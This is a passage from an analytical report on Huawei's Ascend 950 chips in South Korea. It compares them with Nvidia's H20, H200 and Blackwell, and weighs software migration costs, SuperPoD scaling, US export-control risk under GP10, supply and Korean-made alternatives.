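| 1.7 times an H20 server's | About $328,000 | 3.3 engineer-years | About 410 engineer-years |
| Equal to an H20 server's | About $86,000 | 0.9 engineer-years | About 108 engineer-years |
| 0.77 times an H20 server's | About $6,000 | About three weeks | About 8 engineer-years |

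The large buyer has the advantage because rewriting a kernel takes about the same effort for eight cards as for 1,000. The small buyer could afford a simple migration that takes one engineer a few months, if its workload suits the Atlas 350. But software work continues after the migration, because new models and new versions of vLLM, PyTorch and CANN need testing. Employing one engineer full-time for four years would cost $400,000 and cancel even the largest saving in the small buyer's column. To cover that salary, a buyer would need at least two Atlas 350 servers if the Atlas 350 delivers 1.7 times the H20's output, or five if their output is equal.

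For the large buyer, slow software would be a greater financial risk than engineers' salaries. Epoch AI considers CANN far less mature than CUDA and expects Huawei's chips to reach a smaller share of their peak speed in use. If that reduced the Atlas 350's output by 10% in the most favourable case, savings would fall by about $59,000 per server. Across 125 servers, the loss would be $7.3 million, enough to pay 18 engineers for the full four years. A large buyer should therefore spend generously on tuning and test its own software on the Atlas 350 before relying on any of these savings.

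All these budgets also assume that the buyer's alternative is the H20. An H200 module cost only 25% more in China and does arithmetic far faster, so a buyer who can get H200s would have much less to spend on moving to CANN.

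## Choosing the Nvidia product to compare in South Korea

Nvidia made the H20 to comply with US limits on exports to China, and those limits don't apply to South Korea. Korean customers can buy stronger Nvidia chips, and some have already announced large orders of them. A comparison with the H20 therefore does little to help a Korean buyer choose.

### What a Korean buyer can order

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, mainly the B300 (also called Blackwell Ultra) and chips from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. A company ordering late in the year would therefore most likely be offered a B300, or a Rubin chip if it was willing to wait. A buyer might find the older H200 in remaining stock or rent it from a data centre.

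Supply is the main difficulty. In July, 권 put Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at 80% to 90% and called its products very expensive and hard to obtain. An unnamed source in the chip industry told the journalist companies were racing to secure accelerators because they feared falling behind. Huawei's chips are scarce too. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 750,000 of the 950PR and 320,000 of the 950DT, and Chinese customers want most of them.

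It is unclear how long Korean customers were waiting for each Nvidia model in late 2026, or whether restrictions elsewhere in Asia were delaying their orders. A halt in shipments to China, or to countries that smugglers use, might not affect South Korea, but it could delay a Korean order if the server's assembler or distributor ships from one of those countries. A buyer should ask where the server will ship from and get written delivery dates from both Huawei's and Nvidia's distributors. The buyer should then compare the Ascend 950 with the best Nvidia product that a distributor will commit to delivering in time.

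### The H200 and Blackwell, chip by chip

The English reports of July 2026 that repeated Huawei's claim still ranked the 950PR below the H200. TrendForce (2025) had already placed the H200 above China's own AI chips, though below Blackwell. A Tom's Hardware article puts the 950PR "somewhere in between" the H100 and the H200, while noting that it trails the H200 in both arithmetic speed and bandwidth. By specification, however, the Atlas 350 card falls between them only in memory size. The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed, about 2.5 times that of the Atlas 350 in FP8, and even the H100 has more than twice the card's bandwidth.

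| | Atlas 350 (950PR) | 950DT, as in the SuperPoD | H200 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, FP4 | 1.56 PFLOPS | 1.78 PFLOPS | No FP4 arithmetic | 13.5 PFLOPS (B300) |
| Peak speed, FP8 | 0.80 PFLOPS | 0.92 PFLOPS | 1.98 PFLOPS | About 4.5 PFLOPS (B200) |
| Memory size | Up to 112 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB | 288 GB (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.4 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s (B200 and B300) |

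In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model in 8 bits, with an 8,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, a single user would on paper get the answer in about 7.9 seconds from an H200, 12.5 from an H20 and 26.4 from an Atlas 350. With many users, the H200 has room for 54 conversations at once and needs 0.84 seconds of chip time per request, while the Atlas 350 needs 2.6, so the H200 could complete about 3.2 times as many requests as the Atlas 350. If the B300 is as fast as the B200 in FP8, it could complete about seven times as many.

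Even if the Atlas 350 ran all of prefill in FP4, the H200 would still complete about 1.9 times as many requests while storing its weights in 4 bits and calculating in 8. Running all of prefill in FP4 would also probably reduce accuracy too much.

The H200 also changes the cost comparison. At the Chinese prices of 80,000 yuan for the 950PR and 187,500 yuan for the H200, a buyer would get about a third more work from H200s for the same spending on chips in the 8-bit example. A buyer planning for four years could wait about a year for H200s and still get as much work done by the end as with 950PRs bought at the start. Korean prices could change that result, but a buyer has no reason to assume that Huawei's chip costs less for the same work.

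The 950DT does better than the 950PR. Its bandwidth is 83% of the H200's and half of Blackwell's, and in DeepSeek's tests its decode speed was 36% to 93% of the B200's, depending on the number of users. *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that one Ascend chip has about a third of the performance of a Blackwell GPU. That is close to the 36% DeepSeek found for a busy service.

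Rubin widens the gap again. Epoch AI calculates that the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 in FP4 on paper, and expects Nvidia's lead per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei's next series, the Ascend 960, should only catch up with the H200 in FP8. In December 2025, McGuire noted that no chip on Huawei's roadmap would beat the H200 before the Ascend 960, then due in the fourth quarter of 2027. Huawei has since moved the first version, the 960DT, to the first quarter, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). But Huawei's press release, reproduced in newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), gives 8 exaFLOPS (EFLOPS, or thousands of PFLOPS) in FP8 for 4,096 of the new chips. That is about 1.95 PFLOPS each, almost exactly the H200's speed.

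### How the SuperPoD links its chips

According to Zhang and colleagues, Xu told Yicai that Huawei's individual chips lag behind Nvidia's but that the company is confident in its products once it links the chips into large systems.

Each cabinet of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD holds 64 Ascend 950DT chips and 16 ordinary processors, according to 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*. The chips and processors sit on blades that plug directly into one another instead of in separate servers. Signals travel electrically within a cabinet and through optical fibre between cabinets. Electrical signals weaken beyond about a metre, and 陶 says this limits Nvidia's NVLink, which connects 72 GPUs in the GB200 NVL72.

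Xu said in his keynote that optical links reach much further but used to fail too often for a system this large. He claimed that Huawei had made them 100 times more reliable and extended their range to over 200 metres. When a link fails, the system is supposed to switch to another path within hundreds of nanoseconds, before the software detects the failure.

All the parts communicate through UnifiedBus, Huawei's own protocol. It gives the whole system one set of memory addresses, so a chip can read data from another chip's memory without first converting the request into a network message. Huawei lists 1.68 TB/s per chip for these links, counting both directions, compared with the 2 TB/s Xu announced. That is about 0.84 TB/s in each direction, roughly a fifth of the speed at which a 950DT reads its own memory, so the software has to keep most data on the chip that uses it.

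### Why the chips' peak speeds don't add up

A system's peak speed is the sum of its chips' peak speeds, which assumes every chip is calculating all the time. In practice, chips spend much of their time exchanging data. At a conference in Seoul in October, Huawei's technology chief for the Asia-Pacific region said that 100,000 cards training a model with 10 trillion weights would spend only about 44% of their time calculating (박, 2026, *100조 파라미터 시대…화웨이, 수천개 칩 ‘한 대처럼’ 묶는다*).

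The Huawei executive also said that a SuperPoD with 50,000 cards performs three times as well as a traditional system. If all of the gain comes from less waiting, the traditional system must spend at most a third of its time calculating, since no system can spend more than 100% of its time doing so. That is less than the 44% he gave for twice as many cards, even though waiting usually increases with system size. The two figures probably refer to different models or settings, so a buyer can't use either to predict how efficient a SuperPoD will be.

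Xu himself expected useful output to grow much less than peak speed. The planned SuperPoD would link 8,192 chips, 21 times as many as its predecessor, which links 384 and reaches 300 PFLOPS. The new system's peak speed in FP4 would be 53 times that figure, but Xu expected only 26.5 times the predecessor's inference output and 17 times its training output.

Large systems also break down more often because they have more parts. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 cards, failures interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days, according to 陶. At the same rate per card, a system with 1,024 chips would have an interruption every two days, and one with 8,192 would have four a day. Huawei's rate could be higher or lower. An inference service can limit the damage by running several independent copies of the model, so that a failure affects only some users.

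### Which inference jobs benefit

A 70-billion-weight model fits on a single 950DT at 8 bits per weight. A service with many users can run one copy per chip. The copies don't need to communicate, so linking the chips would not increase the total work they do.

Linking helps if the service has to answer one user very quickly. The chips can divide the weights and read their shares at the same time, but they must combine their results repeatedly for every token. Suppose the model has 80 layers and needs two exchanges per layer, each taking 3 microseconds, which is Huawei's figure for the SuperPoD's round-trip delay. The exchanges would then take 0.48 milliseconds per token. Eight chips could produce at most about 375 tokens a second for one user, 64 chips about 1,330 and 1,024 chips about 2,010. Going from 64 chips to 1,024 makes the answer only 1.5 times as fast because, at 64 chips, most of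 the time per token is already delay. Chips in the same cabinet probably communicate faster than this, which would make the gain from adding cabinets even smaller.

Mixture-of-experts models benefit more from extra chips. If a model has 256 experts per layer, eight chips must hold 32 each, but 64 chips need to hold only four each. Each chip then reads fewer weights, has more memory left for users' KV caches, and can process tokens from more users with each expert. At 256 chips, each chip holds one expert per layer, and any further chips mostly hold duplicates.

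Very large models need several chips just to store their weights, but not thousands. At 8 bits per weight, MiniMax's M4, with 2.74 trillion weights, would need 29 of the SuperPoD's 96 GB chips, less than half a cabinet. Even a model with 10 trillion weights would fit in two cabinets, though users' caches would need more space.

Long conversations are another reason to link chips, because a large shared memory lets the system keep more KV caches for reuse. But some of the caches can be kept outside the chips' own memory. The Huawei executive in Seoul recommended moving part of the cache to fast storage, and presented a Huawei system for this that holds up to 64 petabytes.

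DeepSeek's choices suggest how much linking is useful in practice. It has strong reason to get the most out of Huawei's hardware, yet its systems for live users link 64 to 128 cards for decode and only eight per machine for prefill. A Korean company that mainly wants inference should therefore ask Huawei to show what a SuperPoD larger than one or two cabinets would add. The case for 1,024 or more chips is stronger for training, where all the chips work on a single job.

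### 8,192 chips or 1,024

Xu's roadmap and the Korean reports list the SuperPoD's maximum as 8,192 chips, while Huawei's product page, like 董 and 白, lists it as 1,024. Techzine also reported 8,192 when Huawei presented the SuperPoD in Europe, and described a full system as having 128 computing cabinets and 32 communication cabinets.

The machine Huawei exhibited in Shanghai in July had 1,024 chips in 16 computing cabinets. 陶 says it can expand to 8,192 chips, but the article's speeds of 1 EFLOPS in FP8 and 2 EFLOPS in FP4 are for 1,024.

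Most likely, Huawei designed the connections for 8,192 chips but sells SuperPoDs with no more than 1,024. There is a similar gap in the next generation. Xu's roadmap had 15,488 chips in the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, but the Atlas 960E that Huawei launched in September has at most 4,096. Its total speeds, 8 EFLOPS in FP8 and 16 in FP4, are the same as Xu had promised for 8,192 of the older chips.

A customer could still install 8,192 chips by connecting eight SuperPoDs over a network, but data would probably move more slowly between the SuperPoDs than within them. Supply would also be a problem, since by Epoch AI's estimate Huawei's whole 2026 output of the 950DT would fill only 39 systems of that size. A Korean buyer should not count on the 8,192-chip version unless Huawei offers it in a contract with a delivery date.

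Smaller versions have reached customers. Huawei said in September that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs had entered commercial use, according to TechNode. However, the more than 1,000 systems it had deployed by then contained the older 910C. The SuperPoD was on offer in South Korea when deliveries of Ascend products began there, according to Darth Sahara, but that doesn't show that any Korean customer was running one.

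### Comparing the SuperPoD with Nvidia's racks

With a maximum of 1,024 chips, the SuperPoD is slower in both FP8 and FP4 than the NVL144, a single-rack Rubin system, which reverses Huawei's comparison. Tom's Hardware lists the NVL144 at 1.2 EFLOPS in FP8 and 3.6 in FP4, so Xu's multiple of 6.7 for the larger SuperPoD comes from FP8 and would have been only 4.4 in FP4.

| | Atlas 950 SuperPoD, 8,192 chips | Atlas 950 SuperPoD, 1,024 chips | Nvidia NVL144 |
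|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Announced in 2025 | Exhibited in July 2026 and listed by Huawei | Planned for the second half of 2026 |
| Peak speed, FP8 | 8 EFLOPS | 0.94 EFLOPS | 1.2 EFLOPS |
| Peak speed, FP4 | 16 EFLOPS | 1.83 EFLOPS | 3.6 EFLOPS |
| Bandwidth between chips | 16.3 PB/s | 1.72 PB/s | About 0.26 PB/s |
| Cabinets or racks | 160 | 16, plus communication cabinets | 1 |

The speeds for the 1,024-chip version are 16 times those of a single cabinet, and the NVL144's bandwidth is calculated from Xu's claim that the full SuperPoD has 62 times as much. Huawei still has a clear lead in total bandwidth between chips (a petabyte, or PB, is a thousand terabytes). But it also has far more chips to connect, so this lead doesn't mean its system produces more tokens.

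Since Rubin was very new in late 2026, Blackwell is the fairer comparison for most buyers. The next table shows how many of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks would match a 1,024-chip SuperPoD.

| Measure | Blackwell racks needed |
|---|---|
| Peak speed, FP4 (B300) | 1.9 |
| Peak speed, FP8 (B200) | 2.9 |
| Work done in DeepSeek's live service, by revenue | About 5.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.1 |

The third figure assumes that each 950DT does 37% of the work of a B200, the ratio in DeepSeek's published revenue, and that this ratio holds in a system of 1,024 chips. Linking the chips lets Huawei match several Nvidia racks, especially in decode, but its system uses 14 times as many chips as one rack.

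Huawei's SuperPoD takes up a lot of space. In *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super*, Peddie compares the announced system, which would deliver 16 EFLOPS in FP4 from 160 cabinets, with five Nvidia NVL144 racks, which would deliver 18 EFLOPS. Per cabinet, Nvidia's system would be 36 times as fast. In FP8, seven Nvidia racks would slightly exceed the whole SuperPoD.

The full system occupies 1,000 square metres, or 6.25 per cabinet including the space around it. At the same spacing, the 1,024-chip SuperPoD would need about 125 square metres if it has one communication cabinet for every four computing cabinets, as in the full design. Five Nvidia Blackwell racks, which would do roughly the same work by DeepSeek's ratio, would need about 31 square metres, plus extra room for network and cooling equipment.

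Weight and cooling could rule out a SuperPoD even where there is enough space. Each computing cabinet weighs 1,700 kilograms and covers 0.84 square metres, so the floor must support about two tonnes per square metre. The cabinets also need liquid cooling. Huawei's air-cooled alternative, the Atlas 850E, fits standard cabinets in existing data centres and links up to 96 cards, according to 陶. That is enough cards for the group sizes DeepSeek uses in prefill and many of those it uses in decode, so a Korean company buying for inference may have little need for the full SuperPoD.

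## What Korean buyers had to weigh and what they did

Huawei Korea presented its plan at a press conference in Seoul on 26 December 2025. Its chief executive, Valian Wang, wanted to give Korean companies "a second option beyond Nvidia", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Launch AI Chip in Korea Next Year*. Wang intended to sell whole clusters instead of single chips, and thought Huawei might not need local partners because it could install and service the systems itself. 남궁 (2025) reported in *화웨이코리아 “AI반도체 '어센드 950' 출시 기대”* that Huawei Korea was already discussing Ascend 950 clusters with some Korean companies, but did not name them.

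Both parts of the plan had changed by July 2026. 정 reported that Huawei Korea would sell single chips as well as the SuperPoD and had chosen two distributors. One was SK Shieldus, a security company that already handled other Huawei products. Tom's Hardware named the other as Hansol PNS. Huawei Korea was also preparing technical training and considering a separate brand name for the Korean market, perhaps because some customers are wary of the Huawei name.

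When Winston Jiang, the head of Huawei Korea, spoke at a breakfast forum for chief information officers on 24 November, an audience member asked when the Ascend chips would arrive in South Korea. Jiang answered "세일즈중" ("selling is under way"), according to *한국화웨이 총괄 "하모니OS 탑재 단말기 올해 1억대 돌파"* (방, 2026). This could mean that customers were buying the chips, or only that salespeople were offering them.

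Three days later, Darth Sahara reported that deliveries to South Korea had begun, citing a DIGITIMES article that searches did not find. The summary names no customer, and much of its detail, such as the training and the role of SK Shieldus, was already in the July reports. The first deliveries may have gone to paying customers, or they may have been distributors' stock or demonstration units.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
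|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2025 | Wang announces a launch in 2026 | Public statement of a plan |
| December 2025 | Huawei Korea discusses clusters with Korean companies | 남궁; no companies named |
| 1 July 2026 | Huawei Korea has two distributors and plans to launch in the fourth quarter | 정, citing industry sources |
| 24 November 2026 | Jiang says selling is under way | Public statement, reported by 방 |
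| 27 November 2026 | Deliveries have reportedly begun | Darth Sahara, citing DIGITIMES |
| 30 November 2026 | Huawei Cloud opens its Ascend 950 service to customers outside China | TechNode; South Korea not mentioned |

### Renting the chips from Huawei Cloud

A company may be able to use the Ascend 950 without buying it. Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to overseas customers on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The service had started in China on 30 September. Huawei Cloud kept to the timetable reported in TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

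It is unclear whether the service covers South Korea, because TechNode's coverage lists no countries. 방 reports that Huawei Cloud has data centres in 34 countries but doesn't list them either. A Korean company would have to ask whether it can order the service and where the chips are.

The location matters because some of Huawei's overseas customers send their data to China. A cluster of 950DT chips for foreign customers started work in the southern Chinese city of Shantou in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The cluster is beside a landing station for undersea cables. Customers' data arrives, the chips process it, and the results go back. Chinese companies call this business "token export".

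South Korean law requires a legal basis, such as the user's consent, for sending personal data abroad. In February 2025 the country's privacy regulator had the Chinese AI service DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app, and it later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to China and the United States without their consent. A Korean bank or hospital would therefore need legal advice before sending customers' records to Shantou.

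Renting would still be a cheap way to test Huawei's performance claim, since a buyer could run public or invented text with realistic lengths and repetition. The buyer would need to know whether the service uses the 950PR or the 950DT. Huawei advertises 20% higher token throughput than its previous generation of computing infrastructure, which it attributes to better scheduling, caching and algorithms. That figure can't replace a test because it doesn't compare Huawei with Nvidia.

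### The case for buying

Nvidia's chips are expensive and hard to get, and Chen also linked Huawei's plan to rising demand for AI infrastructure. One large agreement gives a rough idea of what Korean customers pay for Nvidia's chips. Sina's *英伟达将为韩国供应26万块GPU 与三星电子、SK集团等巨头合作AI* (2026), a repost of a report by Korean news agency Yonhap, values 260,000 Nvidia GPUs at up to 14 trillion won, or at most about 54 million won each ($38,000 at 1,400 won to the dollar). The total may include servers and network equipment, so the chips could cost less.

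The 950PR's September price in China, 80,000 yuan (about $11,400), is 30% of that amount. The 950DT's price of 250,000 yuan (about $36,000) is 93%. At these prices, only the 950PR saves a buyer much per chip. Even the 950PR might not save money per answer, because a recent Nvidia chip does several times as much work.

The shortage of Nvidia chips is a better argument for buying from Huawei than price is. A company that has to wait a year for Nvidia chips earns nothing from them during that year. A slower chip that arrives next month may be worth more to it, but only if Huawei can deliver sooner.

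A second supplier also gives a buyer bargaining power. A company that has tested its models on Ascend chips can tell Nvidia's distributor that it has an alternative, and might get a better price or an earlier delivery date without ordering from Huawei. A quotation from Huawei would help little without tests showing that the company's software runs on the chips.

Having two suppliers protects a buyer if one has a production problem or raises its prices. It gives less protection against decisions in Washington, since the US government controls Nvidia's exports and restricts the use of Huawei's chips. So far, South Korea has avoided the tightest controls on Nvidia. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but not South Korea, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final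 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The US rule on using Ascend chips

The most serious legal risk for a Korean buyer comes from US export controls. On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls, published its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*. The guidance warns that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, risks violating the controls and may lead to enforcement action.

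It may seem odd that US law could apply to a Chinese chip in a Korean data centre. The argument has three steps:

1. US export rules cover some goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, so they can cover a chip made in China.
2. BIS considers it likely that companies developed or produced the Ascend chips in violation of those rules.
3. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, finance or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it.

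The prohibition also applies to people and companies outside the United States, as Crowell's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* explains. The third step depends on knowledge, so the guidance matters even though it isn't a new law. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, describes the guidance as notice to companies in the United States and abroad that violations were likely. After this public warning, a Korean company would find it hard to argue that it didn't know.

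The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but not the 950, which Huawei announced four months later. However, the list is not exhaustive, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, and the presumption covers every chip from a Chinese company that meets the technical limits of export category 3A090.

The Ascend 950 appears to meet them. One of the category's tests multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the format. The limit for data centre chips has been 4,800 since October 2023. The Atlas 350 scores 6,800 in FP16 (425 × 16), or about 6,060 if only its matrix units count, while the H20 scores 2,368 in FP8 (296 × 8). The arithmetic speed behind Huawei's 2.87 multiple therefore also brings its chip under the presumption.

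A buyer could in principle overcome the presumption by showing that the companies involved had the US licences needed to make the chip. Huawei would have to supply that evidence, which it is unlikely to have because the United States has restricted exports to it since 2019. BIS also said that it did not intend to pursue companies that obtain a chip solely for technical analysis or evaluation. Buying one card to measure its speed might qualify, but using it to run a service for customers would not. Even a trial warrants legal advice.

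The guidance still seems to be in effect. In May 2026, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted guidance on general prohibition 10* showed its adoption and no later change, and searches found no sign that BIS had withdrawn it since. The November 2026 rule deals with remote access to advanced chips and with chip design and manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster.

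That new rule could even create some demand for Huawei. It requires a licence for US-controlled chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. A Korean data centre with Chinese customers might want to serve them on Ascend chips instead of applying for a licence, but it would then have to accept the risk under General Prohibition 10.

Some buyers have far more to lose from breaking the rules than others. BIS can cut a company off from US-controlled goods, including Nvidia chips and much of the equipment in semiconductor factories. Samsung and SK hynix, South Korea's two large memory chipmakers, could lose far more than they would save on accelerators. A small software company with no US suppliers has less to lose, but its distributor and bank would also be prohibited from selling and financing the chips, and either could refuse.

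Companies with business in China also face pressure from the Chinese government. In May 2025, China's Commerce Ministry warned that anyone who carried out, or helped carry out, the US measures could be breaking Chinese law. A Korean manufacturer with factories in China would have good reason not to announce that it had rejected Ascend chips because of the US guidance.

Public announcements can be sensitive, as an early case in Malaysia showed. Days after BIS published the guidance, a Malaysian deputy minister said the country would use 3,000 Ascend chips in a national AI project. The minister's office withdrew the statement almost at once, without explanation.

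### Security and wariness of Chinese technology

Korean law evidently doesn't bar Huawei products in general, because large Korean companies use them openly. 방 reports that LG and Samsung use Huawei storage equipment on a considerable scale and the internet company Kakao uses Huawei batteries and power systems. Even so, 정's July report described the burden of adopting Chinese products as a likely obstacle for the Ascend chips. The observers cited by TrendForce mentioned local sensitivity to Chinese technology in general and didn't point to a particular security flaw in the chips.

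An accelerator handles sensitive material because it processes every prompt and answer in readable form. It also needs drivers, firmware and updates from the supplier, whose engineers may need access to the machines for repairs. A buyer can reduce the risk by keeping the cluster off the public internet, checking updates before installing them and supervising maintenance. These precautions cost money, and a small company may not have the staff for them.

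Huawei's storage customers have presumably accepted a similar risk, since a storage system holds a company's data for years. Their purchases suggest that wariness of Huawei doesn't stop all private companies from buying from it. They are weaker evidence about the legal risk, because the BIS guidance concerns advanced computing chips, not storage equipment.

Public bodies will probably be more cautious. Several South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025. A company that sells AI services to the government could lose contracts if officials objected to Huawei chips, even if its system were secure.

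### Supply and dependence on Huawei

Later evidence suggests that Huawei did not have chips to spare for export, though there was some reason to think it did in December 2025. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Plans 2026 Ascend 950 Sales in South Korea* (2025) cites a report by the Korean broadcaster MTN that the overseas plans showed Huawei had secured enough volume for exports. Since then, the older Ascend 910C had sold out in China by late August, according to Liang (2026) in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*. ServerNews relays a September report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, although DeepSeek's deliveries may run into later years.

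Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The standard 950PR may be less scarce than the 950DT because it probably doesn't need HBM. A first Korean customer might also get chips quickly, because Huawei would want a success to show to others. The greater risk would come with the second order, or when a chip fails in the third year and needs replacing, so a contract should cover spare parts and later deliveries as well as the first shipment.

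Huawei Korea may also struggle to support many large systems. It has about 220 employees, according to 방, and they also look after networks, storage, power systems and consumer products. Distributors would do much of the daily work while learning about the Ascend chips along with their customers. A buyer should ask who will repair a failed system, how quickly, and whether the engineers are in South Korea.

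Buying a whole cluster could also replace dependence on Nvidia with dependence on Huawei. 권 warned in July that this kind of sale could lock customers in. Only Huawei's chips fit into a SuperPoD, so if the buyer needs more capacity two years later, Huawei can set the price with little competition. The cost of moving software also makes it harder to switch to another supplier.

The change of plan between December and July reduces this problem. A company can apparently now buy Atlas 350 cards for ordinary servers, try them on one service and stop there. If it does want a SuperPoD, it should agree on prices for later expansion before it signs the first contract, when its bargaining position is strongest.

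### LG Uplus and Huawei's network equipment

LG Uplus faced a similar choice around 2013, when South Korea's three mobile operators were building their 4G networks. 권 recalls that the company accepted Huawei's low prices despite security concerns, partly to set itself apart from its competitors.

In November 2013 two US senators wrote to government officials about the risk that Huawei equipment posed to communications between the United States and its ally South Korea. LG Uplus went ahead with the equipment, and several years later it used Huawei again for 5G in the Seoul area. In 2020 a US State Department official publicly urged the company to switch suppliers. Jiang said at the November forum that Huawei is still a major supplier of 5G base stations in Seoul.

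Huawei's low price therefore won it one of Korea's three large operators, LG Uplus, which remained a customer for more than a decade. LG Uplus stayed partly because early 5G networks relied on existing 4G equipment, and the two were easiest to combine if they came from the same supplier. Its loyalty may show that it was satisfied, that switching was expensive, or both. The other two operators, SK Telecom and KT, chose Samsung, Ericsson and Nokia for 5G.

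The precedent is encouraging for Huawei, but AI chips differ from base stations in several ways:

| | Network equipment, around 2013 | AI accelerators, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | A common standard lets phones work with any supplier's base stations | Much software depends on Nvidia's platform |
| US position | Officials and politicians objected on security grounds | BIS warns that using the product may violate export controls |
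| Huawei's supply | Huawei could buy foreign chips and components | Export controls limit its chips and memory |
| Competitors' supply | Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung could deliver | Nvidia's products are scarce |

Only the last difference clearly favours Huawei. A company that turns Huawei down in 2026 may have to wait for an alternative, whereas a Korean operator that did so in 2013 could pay more for another supplier's equipment.

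### Korean orders of Nvidia chips

Searches in early December 2026 found no named Korean company or public body that had bought, tested or refused an Ascend 950. The closest evidence is the talks with unnamed companies in December 2025 and the reported deliveries in November 2026. At the forum, Jiang named LG, Samsung and Kakao as users of other Huawei products but named no Ascend customer. The forum would have been a good occasion to name a well-known customer if one had agreed to be a public reference.

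Nvidia's Korean customers have been much more visible. On 31 October 2025 Nvidia announced agreements to supply more than 260,000 accelerators to South Korea. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Forges AI Deals With South Korea’s Biggest Companies* (2025) lists the science ministry, Samsung Electronics, Hyundai Motor Group and SK Group as customers. Sina also includes Naver, the country's largest search company, which planned to take about 60,000 of the chips. The government and the other three companies were each to receive about 50,000.

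Nvidia made more agreements in June 2026, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited South Korea. ServerNews' *NVIDIA поможет SK hynix, Naver, Doosan, SK Telecom и LG расширить ИИ-инфраструктуру* (2026) describes partnerships with SK hynix, Naver, Doosan, SK Telecom and LG. These can't simply be counted as chip purchases on top of the 260,000. SK hynix, for example, signed a multiyear technology partnership, and it sells memory to Nvidia as well as using its products.

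The October agreements show which supplier the largest buyers chose, but not how many chips were running in Korean data centres by December 2026, because they are commitments to supply chips over several years. The 260,000 chips promised equal about four fifths of the 950DT chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei could not have filled orders of that size without giving up most of its Chinese customers.

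The agreements also came before the Ascend 950 was on sale and long before the 2.87 figure appeared, so they can't be a judgment on Huawei's claim. But they leave Huawei with different likely customers, such as medium-sized companies without a direct agreement with Nvidia. Those companies have fewer engineers to move software and smaller orders to spread the cost of moving it across.

### Korean-made accelerators

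Buyers who want an alternative to Nvidia can also choose a Korean one. Rebellions and FuriosaAI, the two best-known Korean designers of AI accelerators, both concentrate on inference. The table compares their main products with the Atlas 350, based on the companies' specifications.

| | FuriosaAI RNGD | Rebellions Rebel-Quad | Atlas 350 (950PR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, FP8 | 0.51 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 0.80 PFLOPS |
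| Memory size | 48 GB | 144 GB | Up to 112 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 1.4 TB/s |

The RNGD is a small card rated at 180 watts, less than a third of the Atlas 350's rating. It has slightly more bandwidth than the Atlas 350 and about two thirds of its arithmetic speed. Its main weakness is memory size. Stored at 8 bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples fits on one Atlas 350 but needs two RNGD cards. The Rebel-Quad has about the same arithmetic speed and bandwidth as Nvidia's H200. Its theoretical decode limit for that model would be 69 tokens a second for one user, compared with 20 for the Atlas 350.

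These are peak figures and deserve the same suspicion as Huawei's. Neither company has Nvidia's range of software, so a buyer would again have to check that its own models run well. But the Korean chips don't fall under the BIS presumption about Chinese chips, and the companies' engineers are nearby. These chips weaken the argument that a Korean company has to choose between Nvidia and Huawei.

FuriosaAI also has a well-known Korean customer that has said it tested the product, which Huawei appears to lack. LG's AI research division announced in July 2025 that it would use the RNGD after a seven-month evaluation with its own language model, EXAONE. FuriosaAI reported 2.25 times the performance per watt of a GPU system in those tests. The figure comes from the seller and measures energy efficiency rather than speed, but it is based on a customer's real workload. No comparable Korean result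 has been published for the Ascend 950.

### Why silence from buyers is weak evidence on the 2.87 figure

The timing makes it doubtful that Korean companies had tested Huawei's claim and found it false. Reports of the first deliveries appeared on 27 November, and a large company can easily take months to test a new accelerator, check its legal position and approve a purchase. Many potential buyers had probably not tried the chip by early December.

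Companies that had tested the Ascend 950 would have reasons to keep quiet whatever they found. A supplier's contract may forbid customers to publish test results. Announcing a purchase could attract attention from BIS, while publicly rejecting the chip could cause trouble in China. A company negotiating with Nvidia might also want to keep its distributor unsure of its plans. Private companies seldom disclose server purchases anyway, so a Korean data centre could be running Ascend chips without any public record.

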